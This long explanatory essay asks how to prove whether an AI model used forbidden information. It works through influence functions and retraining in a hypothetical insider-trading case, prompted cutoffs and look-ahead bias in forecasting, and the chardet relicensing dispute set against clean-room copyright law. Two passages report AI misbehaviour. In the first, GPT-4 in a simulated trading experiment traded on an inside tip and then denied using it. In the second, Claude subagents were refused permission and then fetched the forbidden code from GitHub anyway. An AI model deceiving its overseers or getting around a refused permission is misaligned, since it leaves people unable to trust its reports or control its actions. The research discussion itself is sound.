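Even a perfect influence score would not show that the model used the secret. The memo might also praise B's low debt, which is public, and that praise might have made "buy" more likely. To separate the two, the bank could delete only the sentence about the deal from the memo and retrain. If the recommendation then changes, the bank has much better evidence about the secret than deleting the whole memo would give. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) compares rewriting and deleting influential examples in fine-tuning, though its aim is to change a model's behavior, not to settle a dispute about a secret.

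### Fragile estimates and a disputed target

Critics have two main objections to influence functions: that the estimates are unreliable in deep networks, and that they measure the wrong thing.

*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) tested the estimates on several image datasets. They were fairly accurate for small, shallow networks but often wrong for large, deep ones, and their accuracy depended on details such as the choice of test case. The cause of this fragility remained unclear, so Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023), started with models that meet the method's mathematical assumptions and then analyzed the measures researchers use to validate it.

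Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that influence functions consistently perform poorly on language models in most settings. They blame errors in approximating the Hessian and fine-tuning that may not have reached a minimum. More fundamentally, they argue that changes in a model's weights don't necessarily correspond to changes in its behavior. MAGIC calculates influence exactly and predicts the effects of retraining very well, which suggests that the approximations cause much of the poor performance. The mismatch between weights and behavior mostly affects methods that measure only changes in weights. Retraining the model and asking it about B avoids this problem.

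The other dispute is about what the formula measures. The derivation assumed that training had reached a point of zero slope and that the Hessian had an inverse. Developers usually stop training large networks before that point, and the Hessians of these networks often have no usable inverse, so researchers substitute a table that does. *Steering by Influence* (2026) explains that the result is the exact influence on "a different object", called the proximal Bregman response function. Roughly, this function describes how the finished model would change if someone reduced the emphasis on one example while keeping the weights, and the predictions on the training data, close to what they are now. This analysis comes mainly from *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022).

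That is a different question from the bank's, because nudging a finished model away from the memo may not undo what the memo did early in training, when it could have affected how the model learned from later documents. Dai and colleagues accept this. They describe their scores as the finished model's response to extra emphasis, not as direct predictions of retraining, and then retrain to check.

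Mlodozeniec and colleagues defend the formula on different grounds. They show that, under certain assumptions, it approximates the result of tracing a sufficiently long training run step by step, and their argument doesn't require a single best set of weights. Their result helps explain why influence functions work as well as they do, but it doesn't establish that the score for a particular memo is accurate.

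### When two memos carry the same secret

Suppose two bankers each wrote a memo about A's plan to buy B, and either memo alone is enough to make the model recommend buying. A test that removes one document at a time would detect no influence from either memo, although removing both would change the advice.

*When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (2026) proves a general version of this for a simplified model of learning. If several training points are redundant with one another, each has a leave-one-out value of exactly zero. An alternative, the Shapley value, splits the credit among them. A document's Shapley value is the average difference it makes when the documents are added in random order. Whichever memo is added first gets all the credit, and each is first half the time, so if the two together raised the probability of "buy" from 0.40 to 0.62, each would get 0.11.

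A court deciding whether the bank used the secret needs to know what the model would have done without it. Shapley values are useful for dividing royalties between authors, but the court doesn't need to divide anything. The bank should remove every confidential document that reveals the deal, including emails, calendar entries and meeting notes, and retrain the model without any of them. It should keep any lawful public source. If a newspaper had already reported rumors of the takeover, the model might have learned about it from the article, and removing the article too would overstate the influence of the confidential documents.

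The analyst who had both a tip and honest research can argue that she would have bought the shares anyway, because her research was lawful and was enough reason on its own. The bank can't defend its use of one memo by pointing to the other, because both were forbidden.

Influence functions handle such groups badly because they add up the scores of the individual documents. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) found that these totals correlate surprisingly well with the true effects of removing a group, but that the errors can be large. Heo and colleagues explain that the sum tends to underestimate the effect of removing similar examples, so they add a term for each pair of examples that pushes the model in the same direction. In tests on small models, this improved the rank correlation with the results of retraining by up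 to 0.67. Basu, You and Feizi (2019) proposed an earlier correction in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*. It works well for linear models, but Heo and colleagues found it unstable in their tests. Since the bank already knows which memos mention the deal, it would do better to remove them all and retrain.

### How much influence counts as use

Suppose the bank does this many times and finds that the secret raised the average probability of "buy" from 0.60 to 0.62. If the model always gives its most likely answer, it recommends buying either way, and the secret did not change what the trader saw. If the model picks answers at random according to their probabilities, it would recommend buying 62 times in 100 instead of 60. Assuming the secret never turned a "buy" into something else, the chance that it was responsible for this particular "buy" is 0.02/0.62,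 or about 3%. For that chance to reach 50%, the probability without the secret would have to be 0.31 or lower.

The same shift of 0.02 would matter much more if it raised the probability from 0.49 to 0.51, because the most likely answer would change. It could also matter if the trader bought more shares when the model was more confident. At 100 shares per percentage point, the secret would have increased the order from 6,000 to 6,200 shares. *Adler* treated a change in the timing or price of a planned sale as possible evidence of use, and by the same reasoning a larger order could count too.

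The table shows how three of the legal standards apply to possible results of retraining, assuming that the bank's engineer knew about the deal and that a court would attribute her knowledge to the bank.

| Result without the secret | Possession (Rule 10b5-1) | Strong inference (*Adler*) | Use (*Smith*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change after removing every memo about the deal | Liable | Good evidence against the inference | Probably not liable |
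| No change after removing either memo, but "buy" becomes "hold" without both | Liable | The inference stands | Probably liable |
| "Buy" falls from 0.62 to 0.60 and the answer stays the same | Liable | A jury decides, but the bank has a good argument | Probably not liable |
| "Buy" falls from 0.62 to 0.30 and the answer becomes "hold" | Liable | The inference stands | Probably liable |

Neither court set a numerical threshold. The jury instruction in *United States v. Smith* required the information to be "a significant factor" in the decision, and it is hard to see how a 3% chance that the information caused the recommendation could meet that standard.

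Retraining also can't prove intent, which depends on what people at the bank knew.

### Whether a court could rely on an estimate

An influence score alone would be poor evidence for or against the bank, because the methods can disagree. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose the method that supports their claim. For example, the bank's expert might run five methods and report only the one that ranked the memo last. A court could reduce this risk by making both sides agree on a method, and on the size of effect that would matter, before anyone runs it.

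A better use for the scores is to find suspicious documents. An investigator could rank the million training documents, read the top few hundred, and ask the bank to retrain the model without those that mention the deal. A false alarm would then waste some time and computing power rather than lead to a wrongful finding of liability. A low score would not show that a document had no influence, because the methods miss too many influential documents.

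Retraining would be much stronger evidence, especially for a fine-tuned model. If the bank removed every memo about the deal, retrained a hundred times and got "buy" about as often as before, it could reasonably offer this result to rebut *Adler*'s inference of use. The other side should be able to check that the bank removed every relevant document and changed nothing else. If the developer can't afford to repeat a model's first round of training, a court may have to rely on smaller models or estimates, which would give much less certainty.

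Access to evidence is another obstacle. *Interrogating LLM design under a fair learning doctrine* (2025), a proposal for copyright cases, says that analyzing a developer's training decisions requires the model, the training data and details of the process, and that neither plaintiffs nor courts have them. It suggests that judges consider the quality of the statistical evidence and request further experiments where that evidence is unclear. In the bank's case, an expert could reconstruct what the particular model that advised the trader would have recommended without the memo only if the bank had kept the original model, every training document, the order in which it used them and the random seeds. Without the order and the seeds, the expert could still retrain the model many times and measure the memo's average effect.

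## Telling a model not to use what it knows

Retraining a model without a document is expensive, so the bank might prefer to keep its model and add a sentence to every question, such as "Ignore anything you know about pending deals." If this worked, the memo could stay in the weights without influencing the advice the trader gets. But the bank would struggle to tell whether it had worked, because a recommendation to buy B looks the same whether or not the memo influenced it.

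Forecasting research gives more direct evidence. Suppose a researcher takes a model whose training data runs to 2023, tells it to answer as if it were the end of 2010, and asks whether the US economy will grow by more than 2.5% next quarter. Researchers call this instruction a prompted cutoff. The researcher can check the answers against published figures, and can also ask the same model about quarters after 2023, which it can't have seen. If the model obeys the instruction, it should predict 2011 about as accurately as 2024. If it is much more accurate on 2011, it is probably using what it knows.

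### What models remember about the economy

In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model whose training data ended in October 2023, for past economic figures without giving it any documents. Its US unemployment rates were off by an average of 0.03 percentage points for months between 1990 and the training cutoff, and by 0.26 points for later months. Its closing values for the S&P 500 share index were off by 0.61% before the cutoff and by about 17% afterwards. When the researchers showed it one day's front-page headlines from The Wall Street Journal, it named the exact day 47% of the time for headlines published before the cutoff and 8% of the time for later ones.

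A model can predict an index closely without remembering its values, because yesterday's value is already a good guess for today's. When the researchers gave the model the index's values for the previous two days, its average error was 0.50% for dates before the end of training and only 0.64% for dates after it. The difference was clearer in the direction of the index's movement, which the model got right 81% of the time before the end of training and 54% afterwards, little better than chance.

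In *Total Recall?*, a US Federal Reserve staff paper, Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) studied the same problem with Claude Sonnet 3.5, an Anthropic model. They point out that an accurate forecast is weak evidence of look-ahead bias, because the model may just be good at forecasting, so they looked at its mistakes. If the model's figure for one quarter leans toward a surprise that came in the next quarter, skill can't explain the error. They found "suggestive evidence" of such errors, even when they told the model to ignore future information.

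They also found that the model often gives the correct publication date for a government statistic, but is sometimes off by a few days. These errors add up across all the major statistics, so on a typical day in the past there is a good chance that the model wrongly treats some figure as already published. A model can't reliably follow a date limit if it is wrong about what was public on that date.

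Newer models also remember a lot that they would need to suppress. In *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*, Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 1,300 questions that the betting site Polymarket had settled between 2023 and the start of 2025. They gave a full point for the right outcome with accurate supporting details and half a point if the details contained errors. Average scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.87, depending on the model and the subject. One model correctly recalled that Anna Sawai had won an Emmy but put the ceremony a week late. If told to answer as of a date between the real ceremony and the one it remembered, it might leave out a result that was already public. The researchers asked the models to use their memories, so these scores don't show whether the models could have ignored what they remembered if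 told to.

### Fake cutoffs and masked names

Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to ignore everything after 2010 and asked whether economic growth in each quarter was above 2.5%, a threshold that splits the quarters roughly in half. The model was right 97.6% of the time for quarters before this fake cutoff, 98.0% for quarters between it and the model's real cutoff, and only 40% for quarters after the real cutoff. The 40% figure comes from at most six quarters, but the 98.0% figure is enough to show that the instruction failed, because no forecaster in 2010 could have predicted the next thirteen years that accurately.

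Another approach is to hide what the question is about by replacing names, dates, places and numbers with labels, in the hope that the model will have to reason from what is left. Lopez-Lira and colleagues masked the opening remarks of earnings calls this way and asked GPT-4o to identify the company. One set of remarks read like almost any manufacturer's report, with production bottlenecks, delayed shipments and a plan to spend more on marketing. The model correctly named Ethan Allen, a furniture company, and the first quarter of 2018. It identified every masked call from Apple, Meta and Microsoft, and for Apple it also got the quarter and year right 93% of the time.

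These are among the most widely discussed companies in the world, so masking may work better for obscure ones. Lopez-Lira and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model predicted share prices better from anonymized headlines than from the originals, even for dates inside the training period, apparently because its general associations with a company interfered with its reading of the news. But a model's failure to name the company doesn't show that masking worked, because it may still recognize the industry and the year, and recall that the industry had a bad year.

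The bank could also remove B's name from the filings before the trader's question reaches the model. A model trained on those filings might still identify B from its debt and cash figures.

### Direct and indirect questions

GPT-4o's failure on growth figures doesn't mean that prompted cutoffs never change anything. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, wrote three sets of questions whose answers should change when a model forgets everything after a given date:

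- 675 questions about facts, such as who the US president is
- 303 questions about the meanings of words, such as "TikTok", which before the app existed could only suggest the sound of a clock
- 689 questions about the consequences of a later event that the question doesn't mention

They gave all three sets to GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, first normally and then with an instruction to assume the model had learned nothing after a certain date. For facts and consequences, they counted a success whenever the instruction changed the answer. For word meanings, the definition given under the instruction had to be closer to the old sense of the word. Success averaged about 82.5% for facts, 70.0% for word meanings and 19.2% for consequences.

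A question about the Tokyo Olympics shows why the third set is so much harder. A model told to answer with a 2018 knowledge cutoff has to say which year the Games take place. In 2018 everyone expected them in 2020, but the COVID-19 pandemic delayed them to 2021. If the question were whether COVID-19 exists, the answer itself would be the forbidden fact, and the model would only have to check its date. The Olympics question doesn't mention the pandemic, so the model has to infer that "2021" depends on it, that it came after 2018, and that the four-year cycle would otherwise have put the Games in 2020. The models usually gave the real-world answer.

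Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, did much better on this set. With the first of two versions of the instruction, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 72% of the questions and OpenAI's o3 on 48%, compared with about 15% for DeepSeek-V3 and 14% for GPT-4o. The reasoning models had no such advantage on facts or word meanings. This difference supports the idea that the set is hard because models must trace what follows from the forbidden event.

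The trader's question about B resembles the Olympics question. The trader asks whether to buy B's shares, not who is buying B, so the secret matters to the answer only because it is likely to affect the price. If the same pattern holds for takeovers, telling the model to ignore pending deals would usually stop it from naming the buyer, but would much less often stop the deal from affecting its advice. The bank could then be worse off in one respect, because it would lose the most obvious sign of the problem.

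### Restating the limit

The wording of the instruction also matters. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (Asai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested several additions to the basic instruction on the same three sets of questions. One told the model to first write a short sentence stating its cutoff. Another also told it to write a sentence listing relevant facts with their years. The paper compared these with the common technique of telling a model to think step by step.

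The table shows how often each model chose the answer that was correct under the cutoff on the questions about consequences.

| Model | Basic instruction | Step by step | Restate the limit | Restate, then list dated facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39.0% | 32.6% | 53.2% | 58.6% |
| GPT-4o | 50.5% | 25.1% | 64.6% | 66.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.6% | 61.2% | 68.4% | 70.2% |

Restating the limit helped all three models. Thinking step by step halved GPT-4o's score, hurt Llama and made almost no difference to gpt-oss-120b. Asai and colleagues suspect that working through a question makes the model recall relevant events from after the cutoff, which lead it back to the real-world answer. Reasoning models did well, which seems to conflict with this, but training a model to reason is different from asking an ordinary model to write out its steps. Neither paper isolates what caused the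 different results.

The success rates in the two papers are not comparable. With the same basic instruction, GPT-4o succeeded on 14% of these questions in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* and on 57% in Asai and colleagues' tests, even when they also counted any departure from the real-world answer as a success. Asai and colleagues dropped every question that any of their models got wrong without a cutoff, and they offered four possible answers, while the earlier paper describes two. Choices like these may explain the gap, so a bank can't use any single percentage to predict how often its own model would obey. Comparisons between instructions within one paper are more trustworthy.

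Asai and colleagues also asked Llama 3.3 70B whether 900 wars, battles and other events had ever happened, with cutoffs up to nine years before each event. The model correctly answered "no" 72% of the time under the basic instruction, and about 90% of the time with the limit restated and dated facts listed. But "no" was always the right answer, so a model that had become less likely to say "yes" to any question would also have scored well. A good test would include events from before the cutoff, to check that the model still uses the knowledge it is allowed to use.

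### Is pretending not to know the same as not using?

One objection to all these tests is that a model has to consult the forbidden knowledge to leave it out. In an example from Asai and colleagues, a model was told to use only what was known by the end of 2020 and asked whether El Salvador has adopted Bitcoin as legal tender. Told to think step by step, the model wrote that El Salvador's legislature had voted for this on June 9, 2021, added that it had no information about events after 2020, and answered "no". The answer counts as a success, even though the model had just stated the fact it was supposed not to know.

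Most answers don't show their origin so plainly. If a model says that the Tokyo Olympics will be in 2020, the instruction may have steered it toward the way people wrote about the Games before 2018, in which case its knowledge of the pandemic played no part. Or it may have recalled the delay and then given the original date. It might also have relied on the official name, which stayed "Tokyo 2020" when the Games took place in 2021. The objection is therefore too strong if it means that a model must always use the knowledge it leaves out, but a changed answer doesn't show that the model didn't use that knowledge.

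Lopez-Lira and colleagues turn this into a formal argument. The researcher wants to know what the counterfactual model, trained only on data up to the cutoff, would have predicted, but can see only what the fully trained model predicts when told to respect the cutoff. A correct prediction may come from good forecasting or from memory of the outcome, and a wrong one may be a real error or an imitation of a forecaster who doesn't know the outcome. In either case, the counterfactual model could have given any answer. They conclude that the constrained forecasts provide "zero information" about it, however the researcher words the instruction.

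This argument holds if the researcher assumes nothing further, but some assumptions are safe in practice. Lopez-Lira and colleagues treat 98% accuracy as a sign that the instruction failed, because genuine forecasting is never that accurate. The argument is much stronger against attempts to prove that a model complied. A model that gets 55% of its forecasts right could be forecasting with ordinary skill, or it could be imitating that skill while drawing on outcomes it remembers, and its answers alone can't show which.

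For a trade, the comparison with the counterfactual model also matters more than what went on inside the model. Suppose a model trained without the memo gives "buy" a probability of 0.60, and the model trained on it gives 0.80. If the instruction brings this back to 0.60, the trader gets the same advice as from a clean model, even if the model used the memo to get there. If the instruction brings it down to 0.35, the model has overcorrected, and the memo is still affecting the advice. A trader who noticed that the model was unusually reluctant to recommend a few healthy companies might guess that the bank had confidential information about them. To check for any of this, the bank needs the model trained without the memo, and training that model is the expense it was trying to avoid.

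The bank can't rely on asking the model whether it used the forbidden information either. In 2023, the safety organization Apollo Research put GPT-4 in charge of simulated trading. GPT-4 bought shares on an inside tip, then told its manager it hadn't used the tip. The tip was in its context, so the experiment doesn't show what a model does with secrets it learned in training. A model's stated reasoning is weak evidence that it didn't use a piece of information, because the model can write a plausible explanation without mentioning everything that affected its answer.

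### Testing for recall

Researchers can look for signs of memory without relying on the model's explanations. In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) ask a model two separate questions. For the forecast, they ask whether a headline is good, bad or neutral for the company's share price. For the recall probe, they give only the company's name and a date and ask whether the shares went up or down that day, with "unknown" as a third option. The combined probability of "up" and "down" measures the model's confidence in its recall.

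On July 28, 2020, the camera company Kodak announced a government loan to make ingredients for COVID-19 drugs, and its shares rose by as much as 318% the next day. Given only the company and the date, Llama 3.3 70B assigned a probability of about 99.99% to "up." Given the headline, it called the news good and explained that the loan "boosts prospects." The explanation is sensible, but the model could give the right answer without it.

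The next step is a regression, a statistical method that estimates how several things together predict an outcome. Here the outcome is the next day's share return:

return = a × forecast + b × recall + c × (forecast × recall).

The forecast is +1 for good news, 0 for neutral and −1 for bad. If the model relies only on headlines, its forecasts should work about equally well whether or not it remembers the day, so c should be near zero. For 91,357 headlines from 2012 to 2023, c was 0.162. A forecast of good rather than neutral went with a return 0.141 percentage points higher when the model remembered nothing, and 0.303 points higher when it was certain that it remembered. The estimate of c was 3.64 times its standard error, and researchers usually treat anything above about 2 as unlikely to be chance. For 2024, after the model's training ended, the estimate was only 1.06 times its standard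 error.

The 2024 result is less reassuring than it looks because the recall measure stayed below 0.0001 all year, leaving no remembered days to compare with the others. The fall in recall to almost zero is good evidence that the probe measures memory, but c might also be positive for another reason. Models remember dramatic days best, and good news tends to move prices more on those days, so even a reading based only on the headline would predict larger returns.

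Gao, Jiang and Yan also found real skill. The model's forecasts still predicted returns in 2024, when it had nothing to remember.

An investigator could adapt the probe for the bank by asking the model whether each of several hundred companies is about to receive a takeover bid, then checking whether it is unusually likely to recommend the ones it seems to know about. As with extraction, a failed attempt wouldn't clear the bank. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* that a failed recall probe doesn't establish that the information is absent.

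### Adjusting the model's output

Instead of asking a model to restrain itself, engineers can change the probabilities of its words as it writes. Merchant and Levy (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, do this with two much smaller models. They train one on material that the large model should forget and the other on material that it may keep. Wherever the two disagree, the difference suggests what the forbidden material contributes. For each possible next word, the method calculates

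new probability ∝ large model's probability × (keep model's probability / forget model's probability)^α,

and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The number α sets how strong the correction is.

Suppose the large model completes "The company most likely to buy B is" with A at a probability of 0.9 and all other companies at a combined 0.1. The forget model gives A 0.8, and the keep model gives it 0.2. With α = 1, A's score is 0.9 × 0.2/0.8 = 0.225, and the others' combined score is 0.1 × 0.8/0.2 = 0.4. After the scores are rescaled to sum to 1, A's probability is 0.36. With α = 2, it falls to about 0.03.

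Merchant and Levy tested this on mergers that Gemma 3, a Google model with 27 billion weights, had memorized. With the method applied, the model named the real targets much less often when asked to suggest acquisitions for a given buyer, and its score on a general knowledge test barely fell. The method takes little compute to apply because it doesn't change the large model's weights. But it is sensitive to format. If one small model predicts a company's ticker symbol where the large model is about to write the company's name, the correction may be mostly noise.

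The bank would also have to train the forget model on its deal memos, which would create a second model that might hold the secrets. It would then have to set α high enough to remove all of the memo's effect, but not so high that it overcorrects. The right value reproduces the advice of a model that never saw the memo, but the bank doesn't have such a model.

### Models that never saw the future

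The surest way to stop a model from using later information is to train it only on earlier text. *DatedGPT* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes twelve models built this way, one for each year from 2013 to 2024. Each has 1.3 billion weights and was trained on about 100 billion tokens of web pages that a crawler had collected by the model's cutoff. A page must have been written on or before the day it was collected, so none of the text is newer than the cutoff.

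Teaching these models to follow instructions also risked giving them later knowledge, because modern people and models write most of the available examples. Yan and colleagues therefore had a modern model turn documents from each year into questions and answers, using only words from the document and a list of connecting words. A program then rejected any pair that broke this rule. To check the results, they measured how well the models predicted company headlines from different quarters. The 2020 model did steadily worse on headlines from after its cutoff, as expected if it had no later knowledge.

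They then used about 61,000 headlines from 2014 to 2024 to measure look-ahead bias. In the clean version, the model from the previous year judged each headline. In the biased version, the 2024 model judged all of them. Both versions bought shares after good news and bet against shares after bad news.

| | Previous year's model | 2024 model |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpe ratio (return relative to its ups and downs) | 3.20 | 3.65 |
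| Change in next-day return per standard deviation of the signal | 28.3 basis points | 33.0 basis points |

Most of the performance remained without knowledge of the future, so look-ahead bias inflated the results here but didn't create them. Yan and colleagues also estimated how returns varied with the difference between the 2024 model's judgments and the earlier model's. A one-standard-deviation increase in this difference went with a return 26.4 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) higher, an estimate more than ten times its standard error. When the two models disagreed about a headline, the one trained on later data tended to be right.

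Some of that advantage may come from the 2024 model reading headlines slightly better, since it also scored slightly higher than the 2013 model on general tests of language and knowledge, averaging 41.8 against 39.4. Yan and colleagues think better training data is an unlikely explanation, partly because another family of date-limited models performed consistently from one year's version to the next and showed the same kind of bias.

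Date-limited models are tiny by current standards, so a researcher can't use one with 1.3 billion weights to find out how well a leading commercial model forecasts. The alternative is to ask the commercial model about things that haven't happened yet. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) does this by collecting estimates of economic statistics before their official release. This rules out memory of the outcome, but it is slow. A researcher needs about 190 forecasts to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a forecaster who is right 60% of the time from a coin flip. Collecting that many for quarterly growth figures would take nearly fifty years.

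Many researchers have used neither method. Xu and colleagues reviewed 18 studies of trading systems built on language models, looking for evidence that each model's training ended before the period it traded in, or for an equivalent safeguard. Of the 16 studies to which this check applied, five gave part of the evidence and 11 gave none.

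## Independent creation by a model that has seen the original

Software companies had a similar problem long before language models existed. A programmer who has read a competitor's code can't erase it from memory, and telling them to ignore it is little proof that they did. Some companies therefore used a clean room, in which the people who write the new version have never seen the original. *Can coding agents relicense open source through a “clean room” implementation* (Willison, 2026) reports that Compaq did this in 1982 to copy the behavior of the IBM BIOS, the built-in software that starts a PC. One team studied IBM's program and wrote a specification, and another team wrote a new program from the specification alone.

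### What a clean room proves

Copyright law forbids copying, so if two people independently write the same program, neither has infringed the other's copyright. The owner of a program rarely has a witness to the copying, so US courts let the owner prove it indirectly, by showing that the defendant had access to the original and that the two works are similar in ways that suggest copying. The owner must also show that the defendant took enough of the protected expression, as opposed to ideas or facts. The law doesn't require a clean room, but using one is evidence that the writers had no access to the original and that any similarity must have another cause.

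In *NEC v. Intel* (1989), clean-room evidence helped a company whose engineer had seen the original. Intel claimed that NEC had copied its microcode, the low-level instructions that carry out each of a processor's commands. NEC's engineer had studied Intel's microcode before writing NEC's. For the trial, NEC hired an outside engineer who had not seen Intel's microcode to write a new version from specifications. His version resembled Intel's in some of the same places as NEC's did. The judge called this "compelling evidence" that the hardware and the specifications had caused the similarities, and ruled that NEC had not infringed.

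NEC's outside engineer served the same purpose as a counterfactual model, since his work showed what somebody without the forbidden information would have written. To repeat the experiment with a language model, a developer would need one never trained on the original program. For popular open-source code, there may be no such model of comparable ability.

Excluding the exposed person can also work after copying has occurred. In *Computer Associates v. Altai* (1992), a programmer had brought his former employer's source code to Altai and used it in about 30% of a program there. When Altai's managers found out, they locked the code away and had eight other programmers rewrite those parts without him. The Second Circuit held that the rewritten program did not infringe. A developer can't separate a model from its training in this way.

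### Copying without awareness

In *Bright Tunes v. Harrisongs* (1976), a federal judge in New York found that George Harrison's "My Sweet Lord" infringed the copyright in "He's So Fine", a 1963 hit for the Chiffons. Both songs repeat one short musical phrase and then another, with the same grace note at the same point. The judge concluded that Harrison had known the earlier song and had copied it without realizing it. That was still infringement, because US copyright law does not require intent.

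A programmer who publishes code from a model can infringe without knowing that the code resembles anyone else's. Insider trading law is different, because the bank's trader can point out that he had never heard of the deal. *Bright Tunes* is less helpful on access, however, because Harrison had heard the song himself. If a programmer has never seen the original but uses a model trained on it, the copyright owner would have to persuade a court that the model's exposure counts as the programmer's access.

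Even if the owner succeeds, access would prove little, because a model trained on most of the public web has had access to nearly everything. In *Skidmore v. Led Zeppelin* (2020), a case about "Stairway to Heaven", the Ninth Circuit dropped its rule that strong evidence of access lowers the amount of similarity an owner has to show, partly because the internet has made access so easy to prove. So disputes about models will probably depend on similarity.

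### The chardet rewrite

Chardet is a Python library that guesses which character encoding a text file uses, so that other programs can display it correctly. Mark Pilgrim ported it from Mozilla code in 2006 and released it under the GNU Lesser General Public License (LGPL), which requires anyone who distributes a modified version to use the same licence. Dan Blanchard has maintained it since 2012. Chardet has more than 130 million downloads a month, but its licence kept it out of Python's standard library.

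In early March 2026 Blanchard released version 7.0.0 under the permissive MIT licence, having rewritten the code in five days with Anthropic's Claude. Pilgrim, who had left public life in 2011, returned to object. He wrote that the maintainers had no right to change the licence because they had had "ample exposure to the originally licensed code", and that using a code generator gave them no additional rights.

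Blanchard conceded that this wasn't a real clean room. He had worked on the old code for more than a decade. But he argued that a clean room is "a means to an end, not the end itself", and that he could show by measurement that the new code was independent. He says he started from an empty repository and told Claude not to use any LGPL code or look at the existing library.

Blanchard also tested what Claude remembered by asking it to describe chardet's design without documents or web searches. Claude gave a detailed account of the library's "probers", components that each test a file for particular encodings. It explained how the old code sorts bytes into classes and uses tables to decide whether a sequence is valid. But it got the hierarchy of probers wrong, left out three of them, gave the wrong formula for the program's confidence in one encoding, and made up names for intermediate states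 that have only numbers in the real code.

Blanchard takes the errors as a sign that Claude could not reliably copy the source. This is fair, but the evidence is a single open-ended request for a description, which is not an extraction test. A tester who gave the model the first fifty tokens of each old file might have recovered more. The description also covered the program's structure, which is the part most likely to survive a rewrite.

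### Exposure in training and in context

Old code also reached Claude's context while it worked, as Blanchard found when he went through the transcripts.

| Date (2026) | Old material in the context | How it got there |
|---|---|---|
| February 25 | A file classifying encodings by era | Blanchard asked for it |
| February 25 | A file for building language models and a file matching languages to encodings | Blanchard asked for them |
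| February 26 | The file that defines the library's public functions, from two releases | Claude read it while comparing versions for Blanchard |
| February 27 | The main detector file, about 567 lines, and the public functions again | Subagents fetched them without being asked |

Subagents are extra copies of the model that take on parts of a job. On the first day they also tried to search the old repository on Blanchard's computer, but he refused permission. On February 27 they got around his instructions by reading the files on GitHub. Blanchard calls this "exactly the kind of exposure I was trying to avoid."

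He argues that exposure in context is riskier than exposure in training, because the model has the literal text in front of it while it writes. He is probably right about verbatim copying. Exposure in context also leaves much better evidence. The transcripts record which file Claude read and when, and the project's history records when each piece of new code was finished. Claude read the main detector file on February 27, two days after the detection engine was finished, so that reading can't have shaped the engine. It could only have affected later code, mostly the code that keeps the new version compatible with programs written for the old one.

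No such argument works for training, because Claude's training on chardet, if it happened, came before every line of the new code, and no log records when the model drew on it. Willison says this training is very likely but outsiders can't confirm it. The detailed description Blanchard got from the model makes the training hard to doubt.

Blanchard's other defense is that he wrote most of the exposed files. A tool that records who last changed each line attributes 510 of the 567 lines in the main detector file to him and 32 to Pilgrim. But someone can rewrite a file line by line and be recorded as the author of every line while keeping the original design, and Blanchard acknowledges that the file contains patterns from Mozilla. Other people may have rights too. *You never actually own a project*, an essay that takes Pilgrim's side, points out that dozens of people contributed to chardet and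 none assigned their copyright to the project.

### What a similarity score can show

Blanchard compared versions with JPlag, a program that universities use to detect plagiarism in students' code. It ignores formatting and variable names, so renaming variables doesn't hide a copy. Between versions 6.0.0 and 7.0.0, the average similarity was 0.04% and the maximum was 1.30%. JPlag found three matches, totaling 47 tokens. It matched two lists of imported modules, two routine setups for a command-line tool, and a list of language codes with a list of settings that happened to have the same form.

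This is good evidence against wholesale copying. But Blanchard's own figures for earlier releases show that the score depends heavily on what is counted. The average similarity between versions 5.2.0 and 6.0.0 was only 3.30%, even though the detection code was unchanged and Blanchard agrees that 6.0.0 was still a derivative under the LGPL. He had added a great deal of new material, which lowered the average, but the maximum similarity was still 80.05%.

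The maximum can also overstate copying. A second tool, Copydetect, measured a maximum similarity of 59.21% between 6.0.0 and 7.0.0, far above JPlag's 1.30%. That maximum came from a three-line file that starts the program and looks much the same in any Python package. A 10% match between the old and new detector files was more interesting. Part of it was the public interface, which Blanchard kept on purpose, but both files also count null bytes to recognize certain encodings and contain a table of encodings that can stand in for one another. Blanchard says that any programmer would arrive at the count and the table from the problem and the Unicode standard.

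A low score also can't rule out copying at a higher level. Corbet (2026), in *The relicensing of chardet*, gives the example of asking a model to translate chardet into Lisp, a very different programming language. A similarity checker would find almost nothing in common, but most people would still call the result a derived work. For this reason, courts applying *Altai* look beyond the text. A judge first breaks the original into levels, from its overall purpose to its individual lines. The judge then filters out whatever copyright does not protect, such as ideas, standard techniques and anything the task requires, and compares only what is left.

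Blanchard's better argument is therefore about design. The old versions ran dozens of probers side by side, each keeping its own running score as it read the file. Version 7.0.0 sends the file through twelve steps in order, and each step either gives an answer or narrows the list of candidates. He also looked at detectors that Google, IBM and a Mozilla engineer had built separately, and found that they use many of the same basic techniques as chardet 7. Like NEC's evidence, this suggests that programmers working on the same problem tend to arrive at the same techniques. It is weaker than NEC's evidence, though, because the Mozilla engineer worked at the company that produced the original code, and IBM's detector drew on the same Mozilla research paper as chardet.

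A small similarity can be better evidence of copying than a large one. In *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991), a publisher had copied listings from a local phone company's directory. Only 1,309 of the publisher's 46,878 listings matched, but four of those were fictitious entries that the phone company had planted to catch copiers, so nobody could have gathered them independently. The Supreme Court still ruled for the publisher because copyright does not protect facts such as names and phone numbers. An investigator checking whether chardet influenced the new version should likewise look for shared mistakes and arbitrary choices. Finding them could prove influence without proving infringement.

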